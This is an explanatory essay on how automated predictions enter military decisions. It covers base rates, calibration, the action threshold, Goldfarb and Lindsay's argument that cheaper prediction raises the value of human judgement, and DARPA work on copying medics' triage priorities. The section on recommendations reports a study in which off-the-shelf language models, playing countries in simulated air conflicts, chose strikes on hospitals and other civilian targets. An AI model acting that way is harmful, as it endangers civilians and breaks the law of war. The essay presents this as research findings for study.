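# Human judgement and automated prediction in military decision-making: how to use predictions well

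## What automated systems predict, and where a prediction enters a military decision

In military decision-making, commanders and their staffs decide what a force will do, including where units go, what they attack, how supplies reach them and when to wait. Their information about the enemy, and sometimes about their own troops, is incomplete and often false. Much of the software that now helps them consists of decision support systems, which give a person information, predictions or recommendations for a decision that the person makes. These systems date from the 1970s. Programmers at first wrote long decision trees by hand, but developers have since moved towards software that learns patterns from large amounts of data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which US headquarters use mainly for targeting.

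Such systems do not make decisions, but they often influence them heavily, as Arthur Holland Michel stresses in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or gives commanders ranked plans.

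Commanders remain responsible for what they do with an automated system's output. Specialists disagree about how much of the work machines should take over, largely because they disagree about whether a human check improves the decision and whether anyone has time to make one. Answering either question requires knowing what the software produces, which is usually a prediction.

### Three kinds of prediction

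*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) defines prediction as "the process of filling in missing information" from the available data. This follows statisticians' use of the word, which is broader than the everyday sense of saying what will happen in the future. The missing information may be about the future (will this vehicle move tonight?) or may be an existing fact that the observer doesn't know (what is this vehicle?), so image recognition counts as prediction just as weather forecasting does.

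Classification estimates what is there now. For example, a drone photographs a parked vehicle, and a model labels it "missile launcher" because the image resembles training examples with that label. A good decoy can therefore score as well as a real launcher. But the vehicle already either is or isn't a launcher, so a patrol could in principle check the label by inspecting it.

Projection calculates how a physical process will continue. For example, radar follows a ballistic missile for part of its flight, and software computes where it will land. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) exempt such predictions from the additional scrutiny they want for other forecasts, because the laws of motion are well understood and the data bear directly on the question. Some physical processes can be projected only a short time ahead. Meteorologists have long records,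 good instruments and a sound theory of the atmosphere, but their forecasts are reliable for only about a week.

Forecasts of what people will do, such as whether an enemy brigade will counterattack or a town will rise against its garrison, have a poor record. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) reports that few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever passed adequate validation. It also lists forecasts of political instability, combat outcomes and a plan's chance of success among the uses that officials and companies have proposed, but these proposals are evidence of demand and tell us little about performance. An observer can infer intentions only from words and actions, and an enemy commander may not have decided yet what to do, in which case no sensor could find the answer.

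### Four steps from data to action

A prediction is only one part of a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and match these to US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Judgement here means deciding what outcomes are worth, which errors are tolerable and which questions to ask.

A hypothetical detector searches drone footage for missile launchers among ordinary vehicles. The drone's camera collects images, which is the data step, or observing. The detector labels one vehicle a launcher, which is the prediction and part of orienting. An officer then weighs the value of destroying a launcher against the chance of killing a lorry driver, and decides. A battery fires or a second drone goes to look, and either action produces new images that restart the cycle. Goldfarb and Lindsay use the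 scheme to argue that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable, but they concede that in any real organisation the phases run in parallel, with complicated feedback between them.

The software also does more than predict. Wood and colleagues describe systems that first assemble a picture of the situation, for observing and orienting, and then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, the plans by which a force might carry out its mission. Ranking requires a standard for what makes one plan better than another. If the commander's staff did not supply that standard, the developer did, and so made part of the judgement before the staff used the system.

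Large headquarters plan by a set procedure, which US doctrine calls the Military Decision-Making Process. The staff studies the ground and the enemy, draws up courses of action, tests them in war games and presents them to the commander. Studying the enemy relies mostly on data and prediction. War games rest on forecasts of how people will react, which are the weakest kind of prediction. The commander uses judgement to choose a course of action, and the resulting orders begin the action. How software should fit into this procedure is still fairly open. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes research on joining AI to doctrinal planning as limited.

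### Many small choices

It is natural to picture the decision as the moment when a commander says yes. The cycle by which US forces plan a day's air strikes shows how much comes earlier. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, set out its stages, which take 72 hours from the first guidance to the start of flying and routinely handle hundreds of targets. Beside the four steps of a decision it looks roughly like this:

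| Stage | Hours before flying | What people settle | Steps chiefly involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | What the air effort should achieve | Judgement |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Which targets go on the list, and in what order | Data, prediction, judgement |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Which weapons, aircraft and supporting flights serve each target | Prediction, judgement |
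| Orders | 18 to 12 | Refuelling, call signs, radio frequencies, airspace | Preparation for action |
| Execution | The 24-hour flying day | How to adapt to events | All four |
| Assessment | During and after | What the strikes achieved | Data, prediction |

Human judgement enters first in the guidance and again at later steps. If the target is a building, planners must choose whether to make it unusable temporarily or permanently, or to destroy what is inside. Each aim calls for a different weapon or a different number of weapons, and so poses a different risk to people living next door. This choice settles much of what the commander later approves, though few people would call it "the decision".

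The essay *AI Enabled Decisions*, published by E-International Relations in 2022, compares the process to a recipe, in which changing an early ingredient changes the dish no matter who serves it. Its best example is the decision point, a moment in an operation when planners expect the commander will have to make a choice. Staffs list these moments in a table with prepared responses. During the operation, someone has to recognise that the moment has arrived, and that recognition is a prediction. A false report that enemy armour has crossed a river could therefore trigger an order that the staff sensibly prepared for a real crossing.

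The essay's argument is conceptual, and it does not measure how much software changes outcomes. A fully manual process can also be unsafe. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides. The lists become inconsistent between headquarters, until the mismatched versions risk harm to civilians or friendly troops. Still, a rule that a human must approve the strike covers only one of dozens of decisions, and predictions will have shaped many of the others.

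### What a flag from the detector means

Suppose a drone's detector scans an area that holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. The detector flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 10% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 45 launchers and 95 other vehicles, so the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is 45 in 140, or about 32%.

The tempting answer is 90%. Counting gives another:

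| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 140 flags and 45 of them are right, which is 32%. The same sum in probabilities, known as Bayes' rule, is:

P(launcher, given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.32

The 90% figure is the share of launchers that the detector flags, but the officer needs to know what share of flagged vehicles are launchers. That depends on the base rate, which is how common launchers are in the population being searched, before any evidence about the particular vehicle. Here the base rate is 5%, so ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers nineteen to one, and even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. If half the vehicles were launchers, the same detector would raise 450 correct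 flags and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of flags would be correct. A manufacturer therefore cannot state how likely a flag is to be correct without knowing how common launchers are where the customer will fly the drone.

That calculation also assumes that the two error rates stay the same wherever the drone goes. They can change, without any warning on the screen, when a system is used in conditions that differ from those of its training and testing, which is called a context shift. Probasco and colleagues, in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, describe a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston and would not necessarily work on German or Russian landscapes.

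An overall accuracy figure does not help much either. The detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but a broken detector that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

Of the 100 mistakes, the 95 wrong flags are false positives and the 5 launchers without a flag are false negatives, or misses. An engineer can usually make this type of detector more sensitive, so that it finds more launchers but raises more false alarms, or less sensitive, with the opposite result. The right setting depends on what follows a flag. If the battery fires on every flag, it fires on 95 vehicles that are not launchers, some of them perhaps with families inside. If a flag only sends a second drone to look, the 95 wrong flags use up some fuel and time, while each of the 5 missed launchers may later fire on a town. People have to judge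 how many wrong strikes they would accept to avoid missing one launcher, because that number cannot be calculated from the detector's data.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80% happen. Suppose the screen prints "90%" beside each of the 140 flags. If that figure were calibrated, 126 of the flagged vehicles would be launchers, but only 45 are. Printing "32%" would be calibrated for the flags as a group. Calibration alone does not make a prediction useful. A program that printed "5%" beside all 1,000 vehicles would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the officer tell one vehicle from another. It is also impossible to check calibration on a single case, because a 32% forecast can be good whether or not the vehicle turns out to be a launcher.

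People are not well calibrated either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed almost 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements to which they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The first gap is larger, so the officials leaned towards false positives, believing things that were not true. The bias looked much the same for questions about the present and the future. These were quick answers to a questionnaire, and finished staff work may well be better. But an officer who checks a system's flag under time pressure is also relying on quick intuition, so it would be a mistake to treat human review as a precise check on a faulty system.

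### Probabilities, ranked lists and recommended plans

Systems differ in how much they leave for the user to do, and those that give a probability leave the most. But the user may not be able to tell from the number what the base rate is, in what conditions the developers tested the model, or whether the number is a calibrated frequency or only a score for resemblance. Two systems may both show "90%" for objects they identify as launchers, when nine in ten of those objects are launchers on one system and only three in ten on the other.

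A ranked list hides more. If the 140 flags are sorted by score, the vehicle at the top looks like a launcher because of its position, although the probability that it is one could be 95% or 40%. The list also hides the gap between first and second place, and it omits the 5 missed launchers. If it ranks by importance too, it reflects value judgements as well as predictions. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes software that orders targets or tasks by criteria the command sets beforehand, such as criticality, the window of opportunity and the availability of assets. If one target matters more but another is about to drive away, their order depends on the weight given to each criterion. The command may have chosen those weights last month with a different battle in mind, but the user sees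 only the order.

Classification, forecast and judgement are hardest to tell apart in a recommended plan. The ICRC gives the example of a message that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat, and recommends a long-range artillery strike as the "best course of action". Identifying the tank is a classification, saying that it poses a threat is at least partly a forecast about the crew, and choosing the best course of action is a judgement about what is worth hitting and at what risk to others. The message gives only one percentage, so a reader cannot tell how much of this the 85% covers. Drawing on Holland Michel, the ICRC worries that software may merge steps in which people used to take part, until the human can only approve or reject the result.

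Asking for several plans helps somewhat, because a commander can compare them. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that produces multiple courses of action. But if all the plans rest on the same mistaken forecast of the enemy, comparing them will not reveal the mistake. Explanations are another remedy. The Brazilian proposal requires a justification that the user can trace to its data sources, which is a sound requirement if the trace is genuine. However, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can generate made-up reasons that fit what the user expects, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such reasons made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

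People can rely too much or too little on a system's output, whatever its form. Automation bias is relying on the output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer shows it by treating every flag from the detector as 90% certain, when only about one in three flagged vehicles is a launcher. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. A crew shows it by switching the detector off after its first two flags turn out to be lorries and going back to picking vehicles at random, even though only one in twenty vehicles is a launcher.

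## The view that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable

Avi Goldfarb, a professor of marketing who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, argue that the more prediction armed forces automate, the more human judgement they will need, and that wars may become longer and less decisive. Much writing on military AI assumes instead that machines will replace people and that war will speed up as a result. Goldfarb and Lindsay made their case in a 2020 essay for the Brookings Institution and developed it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal *International Security*.

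### Why a cheaper input raises the value of the others

The reasoning comes from business economics. *Prediction Machines* (2018), by Goldfarb and his fellow economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, treats machine learning as a fall in the price of prediction. When the price of something falls, people use more of it and also want more of its complements, the goods they use with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of bread and butter. If bread becomes cheaper, the market for butter grows. Steven Fino, a US Air Force officer, explained the book to military readers in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*.

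Data and judgement are the complements of prediction. Before the army had its launcher detector, nobody had time to examine 1,000 vehicles in drone footage. Now the detector checks them all and flags 140. This gives the army 140 decisions it didn't face before, because somebody has to choose whether to fire, send a second drone or do nothing about each flagged vehicle.

The detector also needs data at three stages: labelled images for training, footage from the current flight, and feedback on what the flagged vehicles turned out to be. Feedback comes only from real use, so a system is more likely to be wrong when it first enters service, as Fino's review for The Strategy Bridge explains. Somebody must decide what error rate is acceptable for that first release. Feedback is also hard to get in war, since a battery that destroys a vehicle from a distance may never learn what it hit.

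The argument so far shows that judgement becomes more valuable. To show that people become more important, it also needs the premise that machines cannot supply the judgement themselves. The argument depends mostly on this premise, and the economics of complements provides no evidence for it. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that, given enough good data, a computer may pursue a stated goal better than a person would. But they hold that machines don't understand why a prediction matters, or under what conditions it stops mattering. In a military setting, judgement mainly means stating the objectives and the limits, including the rules of engagement, and these depend on political preferences and moral values. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect software to help somewhat with managing an operation, which mixes prediction with judgement, but not to replace the leader who gives troops a reason to fight.

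Goldfarb and Lindsay allow an exception. Sometimes people can specify judgement in advance, by stating precisely which action to take under which conditions. They can then write it into software, so that a single decision covers thousands of cases. In the essay's medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so a developer could program the treatment in and leave the doctor little to do. For diabetes, depression and hypertension, the right treatment varies with the patient, so a doctor has to look at the prediction and decide. In an army, specifying judgement in advance tends to concentrate decisions at the top. When people cannot specify it, decisions move down to whoever sees the details.

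Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue from history that at each stage of automation, human work moved to another part of the decision rather than disappearing. Industrial-age forces mechanised movement and firepower, later forces digitised the collection of information, and AI is now automating its interpretation. Armies once made up for inaccurate weapons with massed musket fire and area bombing. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit chosen targets, but choosing the targets required more elaborate command. Mechanisation and digitisation show that automating one step can increase the work at the next, but two episodes are a fairly thin basis for predicting what will happen with AI.

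### Four kinds of task

If the exception is real, it matters in practice which military tasks fall under it. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by whether relevant data are plentiful or sparse and whether the judgement is well defined or difficult. The general examples below are theirs, and the particular tasks illustrate those examples.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage. Logistics and administration, such as reordering lorry tyres before a depot runs out | Automation is risky. Targeting errors, such as firing automatically at a type of vehicle that the system has rarely seen |
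| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together. Intelligence and planning, such as searching months of drone footage for signs of a new supply route | People have the advantage. Strategy and command, such as deciding whether to accept a ceasefire |

Tyre supply suits automation because years of peacetime records show how fast tyres wear out, and everyone agrees that a depot should not run out of them. Decisions about the ceasefire are poorly suited to it because there are not many similar cases to learn from, and ministers, generals and allies may disagree about what they want from the ceasefire.

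Automation is dangerous when it combines a clear goal with poor data. An automatic weapon ordered to destroy launchers will attack whatever it classifies as a launcher, even when the classification is wrong. Intelligence analysts have plenty of data, but much of it is hard to interpret or no longer relevant, so people have to guide and audit the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration, and they think military operations usually involve poor data and difficult judgement.

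The table is less useful for deciding where a particular task belongs. Both properties are matters of degree, and the essay offers no way to measure which side of a line a task falls on. A task can also move from one cell to another. After a context shift, the launcher detector may have very little relevant data. The rule "destroy launchers" may be uncontroversial in an empty desert but hard to apply in a town. Goldfarb and Lindsay recognise that data can lose their relevance when the setting or the mission changes, and they make people responsible for noticing. An armed force that automates a task therefore has to keep checking whether it still belongs in the same cell.

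### The action threshold

We can state exactly what prediction and judgement each contribute to a decision once we write down the harms of the two possible errors. Suppose that a vehicle is a launcher with probability p, and that an officer must decide whether to act by firing on it. Let H be the harm of acting on a wrong prediction, here hitting an ordinary vehicle. Let M be the harm of not acting on a right one, here leaving a real launcher free to fire. For simplicity, assume that correct choices cause no harm.

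If the officer fires, the vehicle is an ordinary one with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. If the officer holds fire, the vehicle is a launcher with probability p, and the expected harm is p × M. Firing is the better choice when it has the lower expected harm:

(1 − p) × H < p × M

Adding p × H to both sides gives H < p × (H + M), and dividing by H + M gives the rule:

**act when p > H ÷ (H + M)**

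The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the officer does not need to put an absolute value on either.

A flagged vehicle is a launcher with a probability of about 32%. Whether that is enough depends on the harms:

| How the two harms compare | Threshold | Act on a 32% flag? |
|---|---|---|
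| Acting wrongly is nine times as bad (H = 9M) | 90% | No |
| The two errors are equally bad (H = M) | 50% | No |
| Failing to act is nine times as bad (M = 9H) | 10% | Yes |

Firing on all 140 flagged vehicles would mean 95 wrong strikes, while holding fire on all of them would leave 45 launchers in action. If the two errors are equally bad, holding fire is better. Firing becomes better only if missing a launcher is more than about 2.1 times (95 ÷ 45) as bad as hitting the wrong vehicle.

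The threshold also depends on the action. Sending a second drone to look at an ordinary vehicle wastes some fuel and time, so H is small and the threshold may be as low as 10%. It is therefore consistent for an officer to refuse to fire on a flagged vehicle but still send a drone to inspect it. Only 5 of the 860 unflagged vehicles are launchers, a probability of about 0.6%, which is too low to justify sending even the drone.

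In this scheme, people set the threshold for acting on the probability that the machine estimates. Two officers may agree on the 32% but disagree about whether to fire because they weigh the harms differently, and more images of the vehicle will not show which of them has weighed the harms correctly.

The formula also shows how a wrong probability can lead to a bad decision even when the officer has thought carefully about values. Suppose the officer considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a missed launcher, which sets the threshold at 80%. If the screen shows an uncalibrated "90%", the officer fires, even though only about one in three vehicles with that score is a launcher. This is why Goldfarb and Lindsay insist on good data as well as clear judgement.

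Real decisions are more complicated. They often involve more than two options, and a commander may learn more by waiting. A correct strike may still kill bystanders, and the rules of engagement may forbid a strike whatever the probability. The arithmetic is still helpful because, to do it, people must state which error they fear more and by how much.

The case for judgement also assumes that predictions are uncertain. If the detector were perfect, every probability would be 0% or 100%, and any threshold between them would lead to the same action. People would still have to decide whether launchers were worth attacking at all, but they would no longer have to weigh one error against the other. So cheaper prediction increases the number of decisions, but weighing errors matters less in each of them as predictions improve. The claim that people will become more important is therefore strongest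 if predictions in war remain uncertain. Fino notes in The Strategy Bridge that forces are most likely to use such tools where prediction is hard, and that the remaining uncertainty can require more human judgement. Those who doubt that anyone can predict war from past data give reasons to expect that uncertainty to last.

### Junior ranks and the enemy's response

If judgement can't be written down in advance, the people nearest to events have to exercise it. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow the idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small decision can have large political consequences, from a 1999 article by General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps. They expect AI to make strategic corporals more common. A corporal with a drone and a detector can reach farther than before. The corporal would have to read the predictions, assess whether the data behind them are reliable,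 judge what serves the mission in a politically sensitive place, and even reprogram a system to handle an unforeseen problem.

Here "judgement" has a broader meaning than in the argument from complements, where it meant deciding what outcomes are worth. The corporal's new duties include checking data and repairing software, which depend on facts and technical skill, and a better machine could in principle do some of this work. The economic argument therefore gives no particular reason to think that people will keep these duties, though they may do so for as long as systems break down in ways that only someone on the spot can see.

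Goldfarb and Lindsay also see drawbacks in a wider role for human judgement. Headquarters have already grown, and their staffs need more education and more coordination with other units. When many people contribute to a decision, responsibility may be spread so widely that no one is accountable. More people can also block a decision, which may lead to paralysis or bargaining between branches of the service. Senior politicians get drawn into tactical detail, and junior soldiers have to think about politics. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's view, buying the software is easier than using it well. They point out that China may have a great deal of AI-enabled weaponry, and ask whether its army has the skill and flexibility to make the systems work in wartime.

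Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change the problem once a system becomes good at solving it. One way to do this in the launcher example would be to attack the data by adding 100 decoys that the detector flags as often as it flags real launchers. The detector would then raise 90 more false flags, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 45 in 140 (32%) to 45 in 230 (about 20%). Officers who still used the old figure would be wrong, even though nobody's values had changed.

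The enemy could instead attack the judgement by parking its launchers beside a hospital. The images would be as informative as before, but even a strike on a real launcher may now kill patients, and officers who had agreed on a threshold may no longer agree. On a larger scale, the same incentive could lead an enemy to spread disinformation, divide allies, or challenge the rules that make a use of force seem legitimate. This is why Goldfarb and Lindsay think that AI could prolong wars. They describe this part of the essay as speculation. They base it on reasoning about incentives, not on cases in which an enemy responded to AI in these ways, and they say little about how soon one would.

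### Recommendations that already contain a weighting

The action threshold separates prediction from judgement clearly because the detector reports only how likely a vehicle is to be a launcher. But a recommended plan already includes a weighing of outcomes. According to a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, the line between machines that predict and people who judge will become increasingly blurred. If so, the software may already have supplied some judgement before the commander adds their own.

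Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, set out to measure this in large language models. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 as released, without military adaptation. In each simulation, six copies of one model each played an invented country in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran each model ten times in each of three settings, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for 90 simulations in all.

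Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from each civilian and dual-use strike by averaging the deaths in three past events. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

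| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Strikes on purely civilian targets were rare among the 252 actions possible in a simulation, in which six countries could take three actions each per turn for 14 turns. But the law of war prohibits such strikes, and every model chose some. The average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike also rose as the crisis continued, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Civilian strikes varied little by region and more by model, though for the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically reliable. Drinkall concludes from these differences that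 a force that selects a model is also selecting a legal and moral risk profile.

We can't infer from these figures how a planning system would behave in a real headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu on which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players, so we cannot say whether officers would have done better. All three models have since had successors. The results are also hard to use against Goldfarb and Lindsay. A model may choose to bomb a port because it gives civilian deaths little weight, or because it wrongly predicts that the strike will end the war. Only the first would be a built-in judgement, and we cannot tell from the list of actions which reason applied.

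Research on hospital triage comes closer to separating prediction from judgement. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) compares the decisions that models made in 1,248 variants of emergency cases with the probabilities that the same models stated. This uses the threshold formula in reverse. If a model treats patients as urgent when it puts the chance of an emergency at 20%, but not at 10%, its threshold lies between the two, and it is behaving as if a missed emergency were between four and nine times as bad as a false alarm. By default, models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families all leaned towards safety, moderately or strongly depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Clinicians could not easily anticipate this weighting. The models differed in how they responded when the prompt stated different priorities. The Claude models, for instance, moved in the right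 direction but generally not far enough.

A defender of Goldfarb and Lindsay can accept all of this, because their essay leaves open who makes the judgements behind a given system, and when. The defender can reply that people determined the weighting inside a model, and Fino's review ends with a reminder that the people who decided what is best are still there, even when they are hard to find. That reply works well for a system with written criteria, because a staff could identify and question their author. It works less well for a language model, because its developers may never have chosen a ratio between missed emergencies and false alarms, and may not know what ratio their training produced.

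A better, practical reply is that researchers can recover a hidden weighting and, to some extent, change it, as the triage study shows. Someone must then decide what the weighting should be, which is the work Goldfarb and Lindsay expect to become more valuable. A headquarters could also ask the system only for probabilities and apply its own threshold. This reply supports the claim that people should supply the judgement, but it does not show that they do so now.

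### Copying a medic's priorities

Software designed to learn judgement from people poses a different challenge. Lindsay himself raised the possibility in a Georgia Tech news release about the 2022 article. He listed the steps that armed forces had already automated and asked when they would automate judgement, or whether some components of it would resist automation.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called In the Moment that is testing whether algorithms can make hard decisions the way trusted people do. DARPA (2022) lists four lines of work: describing how those people decide, scoring how closely an algorithm matches a given person, evaluating the results, and dealing with law, ethics and policy. The main setting is battlefield triage, in which a medic with several casualties must choose whom to treat first. Experts often disagree about such cases, so the researchers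 have no agreed set of correct answers on which to train software.

They train it to resemble particular people instead. The programme looks for "key decision-making attributes", which DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines as whatever shapes an expert's hard decisions apart from competence and expertise. Examples include the expert's values, how much information they need before deciding, and how they handle uncertainty. These attributes include judgement in the sense of deciding what outcomes are worth, but they are somewhat broader.

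*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents test scenarios that each describe a medical emergency with several possible choices, labelled high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. Changing the desired level of an attribute can change who receives treatment. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a system set to give great weight to moral desert first treats a person who tried to stop a thief, and then treats the thief.

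*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a two-step method used by Kitware, a software company working on the programme. A language model reads a few worked examples, then writes its reasons and scores every option on each attribute. A separate formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the profile of the person the system is meant to match. Suppose a medic scores 0.2 out of 1 on favouring casualties from their own unit. The model gives 0.9 to treating a comrade first and 0.1 to treating a more badly wounded stranger first. The formula chooses the stranger, because 0.1 is closer to 0.2. A reviewer can inspect each score and change the profile without retraining the model. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* contrasts this method with traditional systems that maximise a single measure, such as the probability of survival.

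McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report how military medical staff responded. The evaluation team recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from an Air National Guard unit and an army division, and reports results for up to 64 of them. The team measured four attributes:

- how far a person gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation
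- how far a person favours patients from the same military unit
- how much weight a person gives to their own safety
- whether a person would search for more casualties or stay with the present ones

Participants then saw decisions by several artificial decision-makers. Some were set to match the participant's profile, some to differ from it as much as possible, and some were baseline systems not set to anyone's profile. The participants rated their trust in each and chose which they would put in charge.

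People trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched system and a baseline one, however, they chose the matched system 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a small but consistent preference can determine many forced choices. McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted what people did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties, which is some evidence that the questionnaires measure more than how people answer questionnaires.

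The programme is still running, according to the latest accounts, and has become more ambitious. DARPA (2023) planned a phase on triage in small units, followed by one on mass-casualty events. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence, where a decision may have to trade the secrecy of data against keeping a network available. Kitware says the aim is "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which people hand decisions over to the software, and the performance goal is to raise the preference for matched systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. But in September 2025 DARPA was still inviting research on which attributes matter, and told bidders that no canonical set existed.

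If software can predict what a particular medic would choose, as DARPA's In the Moment programme attempts to do, that weakens the idea that only a person on the spot can provide judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception for judgement specified in advance partly allows for this. DARPA adds a way to specify judgement that nobody could write down as a rule, by measuring how a person decides and copying the pattern.

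The best reply is that the experiments measure trust, which Turek (2024), writing about the DARPA programme, defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Medics may willingly delegate to a system that shares their faults. An experiment that tests whether people like decisions resembling their own cannot show that those decisions are good, and where experts disagree, there is no agreed right answer to check them against.

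Somebody also has to choose which medics the system should copy. It could match a medic who strongly favours comrades as well as it matches one who ignores unit membership. The matching score doesn't measure whether an army should allow the system to favour comrades. The army would have to decide that by judging what outcomes are worth, and decide again when circumstances changed, for example if the casualties included civilians or prisoners and the medics had given their answers with soldiers in mind.

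This reply keeps people in charge of the purpose, but it weakens the theory. One committee could choose a profile, and thousands of devices could then apply it without input from the medics who carry them. Judgement would still be human and arguably more valuable, since each choice would affect more patients. But the committee would be exercising it, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay expect judgement to spread down to the corporal. Whether judgement moves up or down depends on how well a profile measured in a few scenarios works in cases its designers did not foresee. The published tests cover only triage and four attributes, so they are too narrow to settle this.

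## The view that machines should make more of the decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to matter more as prediction takes less effort. Others see people as the weak part of the system. They think human staffs are slow, inconsistent and easily tired, and that an enemy who decides faster gains an advantage that careful deliberation can't make up for. Most of them would keep the commander, but they want software to do most of the work leading up to the commander's choice, and to act alone where events move too fast for a person to choose.

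Colonel John Ohlund directs the US Air Force team that works on battle management, which means assigning aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), he compares a battle manager to a good staff officer who prepares information and sets out the options for a general. He wants computers to do that work by going through every possible effect from air, land, sea, space and cyber forces and giving the right commander a menu of the best ones.

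The argument from speed builds on Boyd's loop. Suppose a launcher drives off 15 minutes after a drone photographs it. A staff that needs 19 minutes to plan the strike will always be late, however good its plan, while a program that needs one minute leaves 14 minutes for everything else. If the enemy has such a program and we don't, we will keep giving orders for a situation that has already changed. Whether people can still judge at that pace is a separate question, which the Iran war has made urgent.

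Evidence also supports the argument from human weakness. Frightened people misread their instruments, as the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* did in 1988 before shooting down an airliner. Tired people stop checking. In 1994, Gregory Belenky and colleagues at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research described how artillery teams performed in a simulated battle when they went 36 hours without sleep. Their firing calculations stayed accurate throughout, but after about a day they stopped updating their map of the battle. Early on, teams asked to fire on a hospital looked at the map and refused. Later they fired without hesitation. The sleepless teams could still do the sums, which a computer does easily, but no longer provided the check that people are supposed to provide. A supporter of automation would conclude that software should keep the map and compare every target with it, but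 the findings could equally support having software do the sums so that somebody can sleep.

### What the proponents would hand over

The most precise official proposal comes from the Air Force experiments that Ohlund leads. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, lists three functions that the Air Force asked developers to automate:

- recommending what actions a force can take against a target
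- ranking the weapons or other capabilities that best suit each action
- building a full plan around each match by adding the supporting forces it needs

For a vehicle flagged as a launcher, the first tool might suggest striking it, jamming its communications or watching it. The second might rank an artillery battery above an aircraft for the strike. The third would add a drone to confirm the target and set the timing. The commander would then choose a plan. Space Force colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly describes the aim as going beyond simple decision support to tools that process information at machine speed.

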